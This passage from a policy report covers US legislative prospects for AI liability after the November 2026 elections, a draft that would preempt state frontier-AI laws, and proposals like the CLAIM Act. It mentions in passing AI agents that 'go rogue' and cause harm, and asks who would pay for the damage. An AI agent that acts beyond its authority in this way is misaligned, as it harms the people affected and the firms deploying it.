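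The main terms Hashim describes concern tests and court orders, not damages, so they would give a storage deployer no new reason to keep deleted files. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The final wording would determine whether a stranger could still claim damages under state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

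None of these accounts of the federal bills and drafts mentions protection for firms that make actions reversible or have a person approve them.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation on company liability and independent testing. This improves the prospects of proposals like the CLAIM Act. However, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January, when its current term ends. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

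Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, so liability may be one of the easier subjects to agree on. Experts it cites doubt that current American law covers agents that go rogue, which gives both parties a reason to legislate. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who should pay. Developers will probably be more willing to accept a bill that leaves most of the cost with the firms that use their models. Such a bill could encourage those firms to add recovery periods but do little to improve how the models are trained.
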